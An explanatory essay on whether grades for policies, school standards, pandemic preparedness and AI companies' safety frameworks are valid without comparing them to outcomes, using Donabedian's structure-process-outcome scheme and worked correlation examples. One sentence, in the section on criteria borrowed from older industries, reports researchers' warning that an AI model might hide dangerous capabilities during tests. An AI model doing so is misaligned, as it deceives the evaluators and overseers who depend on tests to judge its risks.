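# Do Ratings of Policies and AI Safety Frameworks Need Outcome Data?

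## What a rating claims and what makes it valid

A rating, or scorecard, is a grade or score that a person or body (the grader) gives to a policy, standard, organisation or test after working through a list of criteria. Public bodies, charities and research groups rate schools, hospitals, borrowers, governments' plans for epidemics and, more recently, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI). Graders often work from documents, checking which policies an organisation has published and which practices it reports. Many do not compare their grades with outcomes, the results that the rated thing exists to change, such as deaths, pupils' learning or loan defaults.

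A recent example is the C+ that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, received in the *AI Safety Index* (2026) in July 2026. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, had seven outside experts grade nine AI companies on public documents, survey answers and test results. No company did better than Anthropic. Its score was 2.66 on a scale where an A counts as 4, almost the same as its 2.67 in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) seven months earlier.

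### Three readings of one grade

A reader may take Anthropic's C+ to mean that its documents are fairly good, that its practices are fairly good, or even that its models are less likely to cause harm than those of a company with an F. These are separate claims, and evidence for one gives little support to the others.

Judging the documents requires the documents themselves, a list of what good ones contain, and readers who know the field. The central document is usually the safety framework, an AI company's published policy on how it identifies, measures and limits severe risks from its models. For example, a company may state in its framework that it will restrict access to a model once the model can help an amateur build a weapon.

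A claim about a company's practices requires evidence from inside the company, such as whether staff ran the tests that the framework promises and whether anyone held back a release when a test went badly. Reading more of the company's policies does not provide this evidence, because the company writes them and chooses what to disclose. The Future of Life Institute admits that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims" and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also believes that companies' practices differ from their stated commitments. Its 2025 press release is titled *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), and in the 2026 edition the institute describes stated commitments at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI as "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice".

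To test whether companies with higher grades are less likely to cause harm, a researcher would have to count incidents, events in which an AI system caused harm or came close to causing it, at companies with high and low grades after the grading. The researcher would also have to allow for exposure, the amount of activity in which an incident could have occurred, because a company with a hundred times as many users will probably have more incidents even if its models are safer. Graders can award a C+ without doing any of this. Yet readers easily take a high grade as a claim about harm. Krishan (2026), in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, introduced Anthropic as "the safest AI company in the world" according to independent experts, and saw a contradiction in press reports that connect its technology with a missile strike on a school in Iran. The rating and the reports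 conflict only if a high grade means little harm. The Future of Life Institute itself has a more modest stated aim, to make safety practices visible and comparable and so put companies under pressure to improve them.

Part of the C+ does rest on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on which researchers score AI models. One example is a list of harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. A benchmark score is also a rating, and it supports a claim about how the model behaves in ordinary use only if behaviour on the benchmark correlates with behaviour in use.

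### Structure, process and outcome

Medicine met this problem long before AI companies existed, since doctors write the records from which others judge them. The scheme that health researchers now use comes from Donabedian's *Evaluating the Quality of Medical Care* (2005), the reprint of an article of 1966. AHRQ, the United States government's agency for health-care quality, describes his approach as the paradigm for measuring quality in health care. Avedis Donabedian divided what an assessor can look at into structure, process and outcome:

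- Structure is the setting of care: buildings and equipment, the qualifications of the staff, the administration and finances of a hospital.
- Process is the care itself, for instance whether the doctor took a full history, ordered suitable tests and had grounds for operating.
- Outcome is what becomes of the patient, in terms of recovery, restored function and survival.

In an AI company, a safety team would count as structure, a test for dangerous capabilities before release as process, and an incident as outcome. Outside medicine, people often merge structure and process, and use "process measure" for any measure of what an organisation does or has written down rather than of the results.

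Donabedian saw limits to judging care by its outcomes. Patients die or recover for many reasons besides their care, some results take decades to appear, and a death rate does not show where the fault lay. An assessor may also want to know whether a doctor applied existing medical knowledge, which is a different question. Still, he called outcomes "the ultimate validators" of the quality of care, and he held that the validity of any other kind of measure ultimately depends on its relationship with patients' health and satisfaction.

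He then softened the condition. Practice that conforms to accepted standards, he wrote, has "a kind of conditional or interim validity", which may suit the purpose of an assessment better. This concession depends on research that links practice to outcomes, which medicine has and other fields may lack. Clinical researchers study whether penicillin promotes recovery from certain kinds of pneumonia, so an assessor who finds penicillin in the patient's record can rely on their results. Where nobody has done such research, conformity to a standard shows only that the people who wrote the standard agreed with one another.

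Donabedian described care as a chain of events, each a means to the next, and held that the link between each adjacent pair needs its own check. Researchers more often skip the middle of the chain, and the more they skip, the weaker their causal conclusions. Some assumed links turned out to be unsupported. For example, hospitals earned accreditation mainly by complying with organisational standards, but in New York City accreditation did not in itself seem related to the quality of care.

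Records could also mislead. In one hospital, the pathologist reported uterine hyperplasia, an overgrowth of the lining of the womb, in 60 to 65 per cent of the operations in which surgeons scraped that lining. The investigator Lembcke put the true figure at five to eight per cent. An assessor who relied on that hospital's files would have graded the files rather than the care. Donabedian noted that assessors could seldom separate the quality of the record from the quality of the care without another source of information, such as watching the doctor at work. In *The quality of care. How can it be assessed?*, Donabedian (1988) still asked for detailed information about the causal links among structure, process and outcome.

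### Content, predictive and construct validity

Testing specialists distinguish several kinds of validity. The written theory test for learner drivers illustrates the three that matter most for ratings.

*Content validity* is the degree to which the criteria cover what experts think they should cover. Driving instructors could read the theory test and check whether it deals with road signs, stopping distances and right of way. A test with forty questions on parking and none on motorways would have low content validity. This check is easy to do because it needs no accident figures, but it is only as good as the agreement among the experts. Donabedian compared two scales for grading doctors, one of which gave clinical records 2 points out of 107 while the other gave them 30 out of 100, and he thought one could probably defend either as persuasively as the other. Mistral, the French company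 that finished last in the 2026 index, also complained about content. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, it told the news agency AFP that the index's framework does not suit its approach to developing models. Mistral, unlike Anthropic, lets users download and modify its models.

*Predictive validity* is the degree to which a rating forecasts a later outcome. To measure it for a driving theory test, a researcher would record the marks of a large group of new drivers and check several years later whether those with higher marks had fewer crashes per mile.

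*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named for. The driving theory test is meant to measure knowledge of the rules of the road. If people who know the rules fail because they read slowly, the test partly measures reading. A researcher could check for this by giving the same people an oral exam on the rules and a test of reading speed. If the theory test is valid, its marks should correlate strongly with the oral exam marks and only weakly with reading speed.

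A test can do well on one of these and badly on another. The theory test might cover every rule and still predict crashes poorly, if most crashes come from tiredness, drink or showing off. A driver's age might predict crashes quite well although it doesn't measure knowledge. For the C+, expert approval of the criteria bears on the claim about documents, but only a comparison with later incidents can directly test the claim about harm. The claim about practices depends mostly on construct validity, because an index that relies on what companies disclose may partly measure how open they are.

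### Correlation, and how noise weakens it

Researchers usually report predictive validity as a correlation coefficient, r, which runs from −1 to +1. At +1, the points on a graph of rating against outcome lie exactly on a rising straight line, and at −1 they lie exactly on a falling one. At 0, a straight line through the points doesn't help predict one from the other. For example, suppose four invented drivers each have a score from 1 to 4 on the theory test and another from 1 to 4 for how safely they drove afterwards. Each set of scores averages 2.5.

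| Driver | Theory test | Later safety | Distances from the average, multiplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | (−1.5) × (−0.5) = 0.75 |
| B | 2 | 1 | (−0.5) × (−1.5) = 0.75 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 |

The products in the last column add up to 3. They are positive because drivers who were above average on the test were also above average on the road. To put the total on a scale from −1 to +1, the researcher squares the distances in each column of scores and adds them up, which gives 5 for the test and 5 for safety. Dividing the total by the square root of the product of these two sums gives r = 3 / √(5 × 5) = 0.6. The two drivers with the highest test scores were also the two safest, but within both the top and bottom pairs, the driver with the higher test score was less safe. The coefficient does not establish that knowing the rules causes safe driving,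 and with only four drivers, one unusual case could change it greatly.

Real scores also contain noise. Two graders may read the same policy differently, and a careful driver may be in a crash that someone else caused. Reliability is the share of the variation in a score that is not noise, from 0 to 1. One way to look for noise is to have two people grade the same thing. In a study that Donabedian reviewed, two judges sorted hospital care into two classes and agreed in 78 per cent of cases at first, then in 92 per cent after reviewing their disagreements. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so the first figure is less impressive than it sounds. Strictness is different from noise. In another of Donabedian's examples, one assessor regularly gave lower marks than a colleague, but both ranked the hospitals in the same order. A constant difference in marks does not change a correlation.

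The outcome has a reliability too, and it is often the lower of the two. One year's crashes are a poor guide to how safely one person drives, because most people, good drivers and bad, have none. Random noise of this sort widens the spread of the scores without adding anything to what the rating and the outcome have in common. In the calculation of r, the top of the fraction stays on average where it was and the bottom grows. The result is a simple formula:

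observed r = true r × √(reliability of rating × reliability of outcome)

Suppose the true correlation between a rating and an outcome is 0.6, and their reliabilities are 0.7 and 0.5 respectively. The expected observed correlation is 0.6 multiplied by the square root of 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.35. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other, so a researcher would find about 13 per cent when the true figure is 36 per cent. Even if the true correlation were 1, the expected observed correlation would be only about 0.59. If the outcome is rarer still and its reliability drops to 0.1, a true correlation of 0.6 shrinks to about 0.16, which makes a useful rating hard to tell from a useless one.

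A grader whose rating shows a weak correlation can fairly appeal to this formula if someone has estimated the reliabilities, rather than assumed conveniently low ones, and if the noise in the rating is unrelated to the noise in the outcome. The formula does not help a rating whose true correlation is zero, because it then gives zero whatever the reliabilities are.

Donabedian's condition and his concession lead to different positions on ratings that nobody has compared with outcomes. Some critics hold to the condition and regard such a rating as an untested forecast. Many graders rely on something like the concession. They argue that expert judgement of the criteria is enough to justify a score, particularly where outcomes are rare, late or beyond the organisation's control. A third view is that the need for outcome data depends on what people use the grade to claim.

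## The case that a rating without outcome data is an untested forecast

Critics who hold to Donabedian's condition object less to the grades themselves than to what people do with them. Their argument has four steps:

1. People act on a grade because they expect better results from whatever has the higher grade.
2. That expectation is a claim about facts, and it may be false.
3. Experts who agree on the criteria have not shown that it is true.
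4. A grade that nobody has compared with results has therefore not earned the use that people make of it.

On this view, a rating without outcome data is untested, but not necessarily wrong. A man who predicts next week's weather from his cows' behaviour may be right every time, but a farmer has no good reason to plan the harvest around his predictions until someone has checked a record of them against the weather.

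### What people expect from a grade

In the United States, the National Council on Teacher Quality, an advocacy organisation, grades the programmes that train teachers. *NEPC Review* (Cochran-Smith, Keefe and colleagues, 2018), written for the National Education Policy Center at the University of Colorado, examines the council's grades for 714 programmes. The council addresses prospective students as "consumers" and says that programmes that meet its standards will produce teachers who start a movement "toward increased student learning and proficiency". A student who chooses a programme for its high grade relies on that promise. She has little reason to care how closely a syllabus matches the council's list unless the match makes her a better teacher.

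People read pandemic preparedness scores in the same way. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, uses 140 questions to score 195 countries from 0 to 100 on their capacity to deal with disease outbreaks. Baum, Freeman and colleagues (2021) wrote in *Explaining covid-19 performance* that one would expect a higher score to go with a lower burden of COVID-19.

The pandemic tested this expectation within months. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, an international commission that reported to the World Health Assembly, considered three measures of countries' preparedness: the index, the scores that governments give themselves in reports to the World Health Organization (WHO), and the Joint External Evaluation, in which outside experts assess countries that volunteer for it. In its main report, *COVID-19* (2021), the panel concluded that the rankings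 "did not predict the relative performance of countries in the COVID-19 response". It called for a fundamental reassessment of the measures so that they better reflect how countries perform under real stress.

The Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which WHO and the World Bank set up in 2018 to monitor the world's readiness for health emergencies, had reached the same verdict eight months earlier. "The ultimate test of preparedness is response," the board said, as Healthcare Purchasing News reported in *New A World in Disorder report shows lessons learned from COVID-19* (2020). The board included itself in the criticism, and in *A World in Disorder* (2020) it promised to base its own monitoring on "improved and predictive measures of preparedness". Joseph Dieleman, a health researcher at the University of Washington, told Devex in *How did pandemic preparedness measures get it so wrong?*,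 "We tortured the data looking for a relationship." Other researchers, who counted deaths differently, have since disputed these verdicts.

The scores remain in use, and such scores can influence funding. The Independent Panel's *Improving Monitoring of Pandemic Risk Prevention Preparedness and Response* (2026) summarises a survey in which respondents named the Joint External Evaluation and related WHO monitoring eleven times among the most useful tools, and the index five times. The Panel's *A World Safer from Pandemic Threats* (2026) reports that the Pandemic Fund, which pays for preparedness in poorer countries, now guides its investments with a measure that combines a country's capacity with its hazards and vulnerabilities. If the capacity scores do not forecast how countries cope, some of that money will probably go to the wrong places.

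### Why agreement among experts does not settle the matter

Graders often defend their criteria by pointing to the experts who chose or approved them. Critics answer that experts can share a blind spot, and that asking more experts of the same kind will not reveal it. The Independent Panel thought that all three preparedness measures took too little account of political leadership, trust in government and the ability to respond fast. Baum and colleagues add that researchers at American institutions developed the index, and that critics thought its emphasis on biosafety was biased towards the concerns of rich countries. The panel's *The next pandemic threat could emerge anywhere* (2025) called the index "rigorously prepared" but still found that it had misjudged the readiness of important high-income countries and undervalued that of some poorer ones.

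The grades for teacher training depend on more assumptions. The council's raters check whether particular techniques appear in syllabuses and other documents, and an automatic procedure turns their yes-or-no answers into a letter grade. Cochran-Smith and colleagues call this a "documents-only" system and are surprised that its criteria include the quality of lectures and of feedback to student teachers, since a syllabus would seem to show neither. The council cites research to support its criteria, but the reviewers report that when other researchers checked 13 of the studies behind its admissions standard, most gave the standard little or no support.

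The reviewers' complaint is partly about practices rather than outcomes, since they want graders to use surveys and site visits as well as documents. But they also fault the council for ignoring evidence that its ratings have little relationship with how graduates perform in the classroom. The reviewers are scholars of teacher education, so they have a stake in how outsiders grade their field.

Most American states had adopted the Common Core, a set of shared school standards that its supporters said was better than the states' existing ones. In *Does the Common Core Matter?*, the education researcher Tom Loveless (2012) took no position on that claim and set aside expert opinion of the criteria. He asked whether better standards had led to better results in the past, and reported that states with highly rated standards had improved their pupils' scores no more than states with poorly rated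 ones.

Several commentators replied that good standards are necessary but not sufficient, since they achieve nothing unless teaching, textbooks and tests follow them. Loveless pointed out that this explains only why good standards might fail to help. If good standards were necessary, states with bad ones should have fallen behind, and they had not. His answer works against the claim that good standards are necessary, but it is weaker against the claim that they help somewhat. As he allows, states with bad standards may have made better decisions elsewhere, which would hide the benefit of good standards in a simple comparison of states.

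Loveless also cited a trial that assigned four mathematics programmes to schools at random. Two turned out significantly more effective than the others, but the publishers of all four described their textbooks as aligned with the Common Core, so a school could not have used alignment to identify the better programmes. Loveless concluded, "Effectiveness, not alignment, should be the primary criterion."

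### Weights chosen without results

Most ratings combine several criteria, and someone has to decide how much each counts. The National Council on Teacher Quality gave admissions criteria the most weight in its rankings, but Cochran-Smith and colleagues found no rationale for its weights in the report. Without outcome data, a grader may have no better reason for one set of weights than for another, and the choice can determine who comes first. For example, three invented countries might have the following scores out of 100 for laboratories, emergency plans and public trust in government.

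| Country | Laboratories | Plans | Trust | Total with weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | Total with weights of 25%, 25% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 30 | 75 | 57.5 |
| B | 80 | 60 | 60 | 70 | 65 |
| C | 60 | 60 | 80 | 64 | 70 |

A grader who thinks countries stop epidemics mainly by testing can defend giving laboratories half the weight. Country A then scores 0.5 × 90 + 0.3 × 80 + 0.2 × 30 = 75 and comes first. A grader who thinks plans fail when people ignore their government can defend giving trust half the weight, which puts C first and A last. With equal weights, all three countries tie at about 66.7.

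Results could show which of the graders is right, but a closer reading of the countries' plans will not. A researcher could record many countries' death rates in a later epidemic and find which weights would have predicted them best. She would then have to test those weights on another epidemic, because weights that fit one set of results partly fit its noise.

In the Global Health Security Index, for example, the United States ranked first overall despite scoring zero for public confidence in government. It would have ranked lower if the index had given public confidence enough weight.

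When the criteria rise and fall together, weights matter less than this example suggests. If country A led on all three, no weighting could put it behind. The psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that equal weights often predict outcomes nearly as well as fitted ones. A grader can therefore answer part of the objection by recalculating the ranking with other reasonable weights and publishing how much it changes. This check needs no outcome data, but a ranking that changes little may still fail to predict outcomes.

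### How far experts' confidence can be trusted

Psychologists have long compared experts' predictions with what happened. Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about twenty studies in which clinicians and statistical rules predicted the same outcomes, such as which prisoners would reoffend and which students would succeed in training. The rules did as well as the clinicians or better in nearly all of them. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, found much the same across 136 studies. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and experts clearly outperformed them in only a small minority of studies.

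For *Overconfidence in Case-Study Judgments* (1965), Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists and students a real man's life story in four instalments and asked them the same 25 questions about him after each one. With five possible answers to each question, guessing would have been right 20 per cent of the time. By the last instalment, the readers' average confidence had risen from 33 to 53 per cent, while their accuracy had risen from 26 to 28 per cent. Graders who read hundreds of pages of policy may also gain much more confidence than accuracy, and they seldom find out whether their grades were right.

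This research supports the critics only in part. A scorecard with fixed points is itself a simple rule, and Meehl's evidence suggests that it may do better than an expert's overall impression. Dawes thought that experts are better at choosing what to look at than at combining the information, which counts in favour of criteria that experts have chosen. But psychologists learned that these rules work by comparing their results with outcomes, so the success of those rules is weak evidence for a scorecard that no one has tested in this way.

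### What the view demands in practice

A grader who accepts the argument has to say which outcome the grades should forecast and over what period, keep the grades as first published, and later compare them with what happened. Until then, the grader should tell readers that this comparison has not been made and should not promise that higher grades will lead to better results.

For rare events, the two pandemic panels want substitutes for outcome data. In its *Press Statement on 'A World in Disorder', 2020 GPMB report* (2020), the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board called for "predictive mechanisms", including simulations and exercises that test how well a country's systems function. The Independent Panel wanted routine drills, with officials immediately correcting the weaknesses they find. It has since pointed to the 7-1-7 target, under which a country should identify an outbreak within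 seven days, report it within one day and respond effectively within another seven. Small outbreaks are common, so officials can collect these times without waiting for a pandemic. Someone would still have to check whether speed in a small outbreak carries over to a large one.

Countries test themselves much less than they report on themselves. The Independent Panel counted 33 simulation exercises and 13 reviews of real emergencies in 2024. That year, 99 per cent of the 196 countries required to assess themselves did so. The panel interviewed a field operations expert who complained about the existing instruments: "They're not telling us whether we're going to do better come the next epidemic."

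### Decisions before there are outcomes

This view offers little help to someone who must decide before any results exist. In 2019, a health minister with money for either laboratories or mask stockpiles could not wait for a pandemic to show which mattered more. The Global Health Security Index was an untested forecast, but she had no tested one to use instead. She would probably have done better to follow the experts' criteria than to choose at random.

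The Independent Panel has been in a similar position. After it rejected the old measures in 2021, it asked WHO to develop new benchmarks. Four years later, the panel acknowledged that many of the newer tools had not been stress-tested or were not working at scale. In 2026 it still described finding a method for assessing operational readiness as one of the field's most important unresolved challenges.

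The panel's own model is aviation, where people look for risks before each flight instead of waiting for crashes. But the industry also investigates every incident, so its inspectors can draw on a long record of what has gone wrong. In a field without such a record, the first raters have to start from expert judgement.

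## How graders justify scoring without outcomes

Graders who start from expert judgement give at least eight reasons for publishing scores that nobody has compared with results. Most of these reasons help justify a grade that readers take as a claim about documents or practices, but few support a claim about results.

### Describing a text

The most modest reason is that the grade describes only the text. The Fordham Institute, an education think tank, said in *Quality Counts 2005* (2005) that its grades for American states' school standards depended entirely on the standards' clarity, specificity and content. Such a grade needs no test scores, just as a reviewer can call a manual clear without timing the people who use it. Fordham could report that the average grade for English standards had risen from 1.98 to 2.41 in five years and mean only that states now wrote better standards.

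Even a grade that claims only to assess a text needs evidence that it measures the text. On the day Fordham published its 2005 grades, the newspaper Education Week published its own, which were much higher for some states. Chester Finn, who led Fordham, explained the difference in National Review (2005). Forty per cent of Education Week's grade came from the standards, which a teachers' union had judged mainly for clarity and specificity, while Fordham put more emphasis on content. Readers therefore need to know the criteria to interpret a grade. The education scholar Ken Howe (2006) reviewed Fordham's next round of grades and found "no evidence supporting the validity of the grades". Fordham could have answered part of this criticism without outcome data, for example by having two experts grade each state separately and publishing how often they agreed.

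A grade for a text also doesn't show whether anyone follows the text. *Standards vs. reality, cont'd* (Perlstein, 2010) quotes a 2010 passage in which Finn and his colleague Michael Petrilli conceded that standards "often end up like wallpaper". They wrote that teachers mostly ignore the standards and concentrate on what the important tests contain. Officials rewriting a state's standards can still use the grade, but a parent learns little from it about her child's lessons. Yet in 2006 Petrilli had told an audience that there was "some evidence that good standards lead to stronger achievement" (Education Week, 2006). Fordham's reading of the standards could not support that claim about results.

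### Holding a body to its obligations

After two international panels rejected the pandemic preparedness scores, the health researchers Michael Stoto, Christopher Nelson and John Kraemer replied in *Are we prepared for the next pandemic?* (2023) that the panels had asked the wrong question, because the scores "are not intended primarily to predict outcomes". They think anyone judging a measure should first ask why people use it. The usual purposes are to hold someone accountable, to improve quality, and to raise money or decide where it goes. Governments' reports to WHO, for example, are meant to hold countries to the International Health Regulations, a treaty that obliges them to maintain certain defences against outbreaks.

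This reason defends scores as measures of a country's practices. If a government promised a laboratory network and hasn't built one, a low score is correct even if the next epidemic never reaches the country. A score's purpose also affects what it should include. Stoto and his colleagues accept that political leadership and public trust matter greatly in a pandemic, but they argue that countries cannot hold one another accountable for having them. A score that leaves out trust may therefore work well for the treaty even if it doesn't predict deaths accurately.

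This argument works only if a country has an obligation and there is reliable evidence of whether it has met it. Self-reports are weak evidence. The argument is also hard to apply to the Global Health Security Index, because no treaty obliges countries to do well on its 140 questions. And it gives a donor who wants to reduce deaths little reason to allocate money by the scores.

Stoto and his colleagues still make a causal claim about results. They say that valid scores identify gaps in capacities that are necessary, but not sufficient, for good outcomes. They also agree with the Independent Panel that the world needs better measures of how health systems operate under stress.

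AI safety frameworks are also beginning to create obligations. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out that California's SB-53 law allows fines of up to $1 million each time a company violates its own framework. If a company has written only that it "may consider" a pause in development, a regulator will find it hard to show a violation. A grader can mark the framework down for such weak wording without any data on harm.

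### Necessary but not sufficient

Many graders say that the practices they reward are necessary for good results but do not guarantee them. Education Next's *Rigorous National Standards* has the subtitle "Necessary but Not Sufficient". Fordham compared school reform to a tripod of standards, tests and accountability that falls if any leg is weak. On this view, bad results at an organisation with a high grade do not prove the grade wrong, because the organisation may have lacked something else it needed.

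This reason is a claim about results that researchers can test. If a practice is necessary for success, no organisation succeeds without it. Suppose 60 of 100 hypothetical hospitals check whether their staff wash their hands. If checking is necessary to achieve a very low infection rate, none of the other 40 hospitals achieves it.

| | Success | No success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that check | 15 | 45 | 60 |
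| Hospitals that do not check | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The 45 hospitals that check and still have infections show that checking is not sufficient. The claim that checking is necessary depends on there being zero hospitals that succeed without checking. One such hospital would refute the strict version of the claim, unless the records of its practice or infections were wrong.

The zero also guarantees a positive correlation. With 1 for each hospital that checks or succeeds and 0 for each that does not, the correlation coefficient is

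r = (15 × 40 − 45 × 0) / √(60 × 40 × 15 × 85) ≈ 0.34

The top of this fraction is above zero whenever some hospitals succeed and some do not check. So a grader can use necessity to explain why a rating is only weakly related to outcomes, but not why it is unrelated to them. If 95 of the hospitals checked and the same 15 succeeded, r would be only about 0.10. But then nearly every hospital would earn the point for checking, so the point would barely help distinguish good hospitals from bad ones.

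The claim that each part is necessary also conflicts with how most graders combine their scores. If reform fails whenever standards, tests or accountability is weak, the overall grade should be the lowest of the three. A state with 90 for standards, 90 for tests and 10 for accountability averages 63, which might pass as mediocre, but on Fordham's account its reforms have collapsed. Averaging assumes that strength in one part can make up for weakness in another, which would mean that no part is strictly necessary.

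If good standards were necessary, poor ones should do damage, and Loveless had already looked for that damage without finding it. Matthew Ladner, in a guest post on an education policy blog, looked instead at the states that had improved most. He ranked the states by how much pupils from poorer families had improved on national tests, then looked up the political scientist Paul Peterson's grades for the strictness of each state's own exams. The three places with the largest gains, Florida, the District of Columbia and Pennsylvania, had unremarkable grades. This is weak evidence against Fordham's view, because Peterson graded how hard the exams were to pass and Fordham graded the content of the standards. A short ranking also doesn't account for what else the states were doing. Still, it is the right kind of check, and anyone who believes a practice is necessary could do it.

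Some graders concede that meeting their standards is not strictly necessary for good outcomes. The National Council on Teacher Quality (NCTQ) gave no stars to 14 per cent of the teacher-training programmes it rated in 2013. Greenberg, McKee and Walsh (2013), in *A Review of the Nation's Teacher Preparation Programs*, grant that such programmes "certainly can produce good teachers", though more by luck than by design, for instance when a student happens to have an excellent mentor. They still claim that good teachers are rarer among the graduates of low-rated programmes, and only data on the graduates' teaching can settle that.

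### Late outcomes and the wrong unit

Several American states publish estimates of how much pupils learn from teachers trained at each college. NCTQ's ratings agreed with these estimates for some colleges and disagreed for others. NCTQ's 2014 *Teacher Prep Review* offered two explanations for the disagreements.

One reason was that outcome data arrive late. In NCTQ's example, a student takes a college course in 2008 on how to teach reading. After graduating, she first teaches second grade, which the state does not test. Her pupils take a state test only after she moves to fourth grade, and the state publishes its report on the college in 2013. By then the college has changed the course, and NCTQ has rated the 2011 version. The rating and the state's report may both be right, because they describe different versions of the course.

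NCTQ's other explanation was that it rates each training programme separately, while every state except North Carolina combined the graduates of several programmes into one figure for the whole college. Suppose a college trains 20 teachers a year in a good undergraduate programme and 80 in a poor graduate programme. Pupils taught by the first group gain 60 points on a test, and pupils taught by the second gain 40. The figure for the college is (20 × 60 + 80 × 40) / 100 = 44. NCTQ could correctly give the undergraduate programme a high rating and still seem to have overrated it.

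Both explanations are reasonable grounds for not judging a rating of the current programme by the states' figures, but they do not show that the rating would pass a fair test. They also apply where the ratings and the figures agree, as the council said they seemed to at Lipscomb University and Louisiana State University. If the figures describe old courses and mixed groups of graduates, a match with them is no better as evidence than a mismatch.

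The delay before outcomes appear justifies waiting a few years, provided that the grader keeps the original grades. On NCTQ's timetable, researchers could compare a rating of the 2011 course with pupils' results in about 2016. They can solve the problem of units by recording results for each programme. NCTQ accepted this in principle. While publishing overall rankings, it wrote that it needed more research on the link between programmes' practices and teachers' effectiveness, at least to guide how it weighted its standards. It gave its data to researchers in North Carolina, who could match teachers to programmes.

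The delay matters more when the thing being rated changes quickly. If a college teaches the same reading course for ten years, the results of its earlier graduates are still informative. AI companies revise their frameworks more quickly. Stelling and colleagues graded the framework Anthropic adopted in May 2025, and the company replaced it in February 2026. To compare the grade with later incidents, a researcher would have to record which version of the framework applied when each model came out.

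### Complex and changing systems

Stoto and his colleagues also doubt that anyone should expect stable predictions about pandemics. Researchers can reasonably test forecasts where causes work in much the same way each time. For example, hospitals that follow infection-control rules more closely should have fewer deaths after surgery. In a pandemic, the effect of one measure depends on many others, and conditions change as new variants appear. Closing borders might save many lives on an island but few in a country with long land frontiers. The three researchers would rather study in detail how particular responses worked, and they worry that too much attention to prediction will distract from this.

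Under these conditions, a score can still record what a country has in place, but the argument weakens any claim about results. If the effect of a laboratory network varies so much between countries that nobody can forecast it, the grader cannot know that a country with more laboratories is safer. The grader also has less reason to apply the same questions and weights to 195 countries.

A grader also cannot know that a system is too unstable to predict without trying to predict it. In 2006, the publisher of Education Week compared its own scores for states' policies with pupils' progress on national reading and mathematics tests between 1996 and 2005. The comparison produced results even though school systems are complex too and many things affect a child's marks. According to Pew Charitable Trusts' summary, *State Policies on Standards-Based Education Over the Past Decade Found to Have*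 (2006), states that had done more about standards, tests and accountability had made larger gains, but those that had done more about teacher quality had made smaller ones.

Neither correlation establishes a cause. States may have adopted more policies on teachers because their schools were struggling. But the correlations gave Education Week a reason to reconsider the points it awarded for those policies, which it would not have found by rereading the policies.

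### Criteria from older industries

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk. They assessed twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. SaferAI had explained in *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management*, an account of its earlier ratings, that it draws on other industries because they have refined these methods for decades.

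Donabedian made a similar concession about accepted good practice, but it holds only where research links the practice to outcomes. By the same reasoning, a grader can reward an AI company for independent audits if there is evidence that audits prevent accidents elsewhere, and if they would work for the same reasons in an AI company. Long use alone does not show that a practice works. Banks, for example, had risk officers and internal auditors before the 2008 financial crisis.

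Some criteria probably transfer to AI better than others. An executive with the authority to stop an unsafe launch seems useful in any company. Limits that depend on tests are more doubtful. An aircraft wing behaves the same whether or not engineers are testing it, but Stelling and colleagues warn that an AI model might conceal dangerous capabilities during tests. A company could then stay within its limit and still release a dangerous model.

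They also note that the older industries developed their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents. So the borrowed criteria may have a record of results in aviation, but nobody has yet built a similar one for them in AI. A high score supports the claim that a company's framework resembles good practice in other industries. It also gives some indirect support to a claim about results, more than agreement among AI experts would, because at least some of the criteria have evidence from outside the field.

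### Acting before a catastrophe

Stelling and colleagues add that some harms from AI could be global or irreversible, for example if someone used a model to make a biological weapon. People might then have no chance to learn from the disaster. A grader who waited for such an outcome before scoring precautions would be too late to help.

This is a good reason to demand precautions early and to publish grades that show which companies lack them, but it does not make the grades more accurate. Someone choosing between two smoke alarms can test each with a smoking match instead of waiting for a fire. Similarly, graders of AI safety frameworks don't have to wait for a catastrophe, but they should still use the evidence available before one, such as near misses, failed safeguards and deliberate attacks by testers.

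A grade is easiest to justify without outcome data when it records what a company has promised. In July 2026, reviewers for the *AI Safety Index* said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if their systems approached dangerous thresholds, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Anyone can check this by comparing an old framework with a new one. Graders have to use judgement to estimate how much the change raises the risk of a catastrophe, and they should disclose when a grade includes such a judgement.

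### When a description becomes a verdict

Graders who have a good reason for a limited claim often announce a larger one. In NCTQ's publicity, for example, Greenberg and colleagues announced "clear and convincing evidence" that a vast majority of programmes did not give students an adequate return on their time and tuition fees. NCTQ relied on documents, which a critic quoted in Education Week (2013) compared to reviewing restaurants by looking at the menu. Measuring students' return would require knowing how well they teach afterwards, or at least what they learned.

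NCTQ attached a "Consumer Alert" to the programmes without stars. Its press release *Massachusetts Teacher Preparation Programs Falling Short in Training Next Generation of Teachers* (2013) said that future teachers, parents and school districts could use the ratings to see which programmes did the best or worst job of training. NCTQ's *Teacher Prep Review background materials* went further and said that its standards identify the programmes "most likely to get the best outcomes for their students", which is a claim of predictive validity. One of NCTQ's 17 standards concerned graduates' effect on pupils' learning, but most of the others were about admissions, course content and practice teaching.

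The council also planned to put its ratings into software that schools use to screen job applicants. Greenberg and colleagues had accepted that some good teachers come from low-rated programmes. Such a teacher might then have missed out on a job because of her college's syllabuses.

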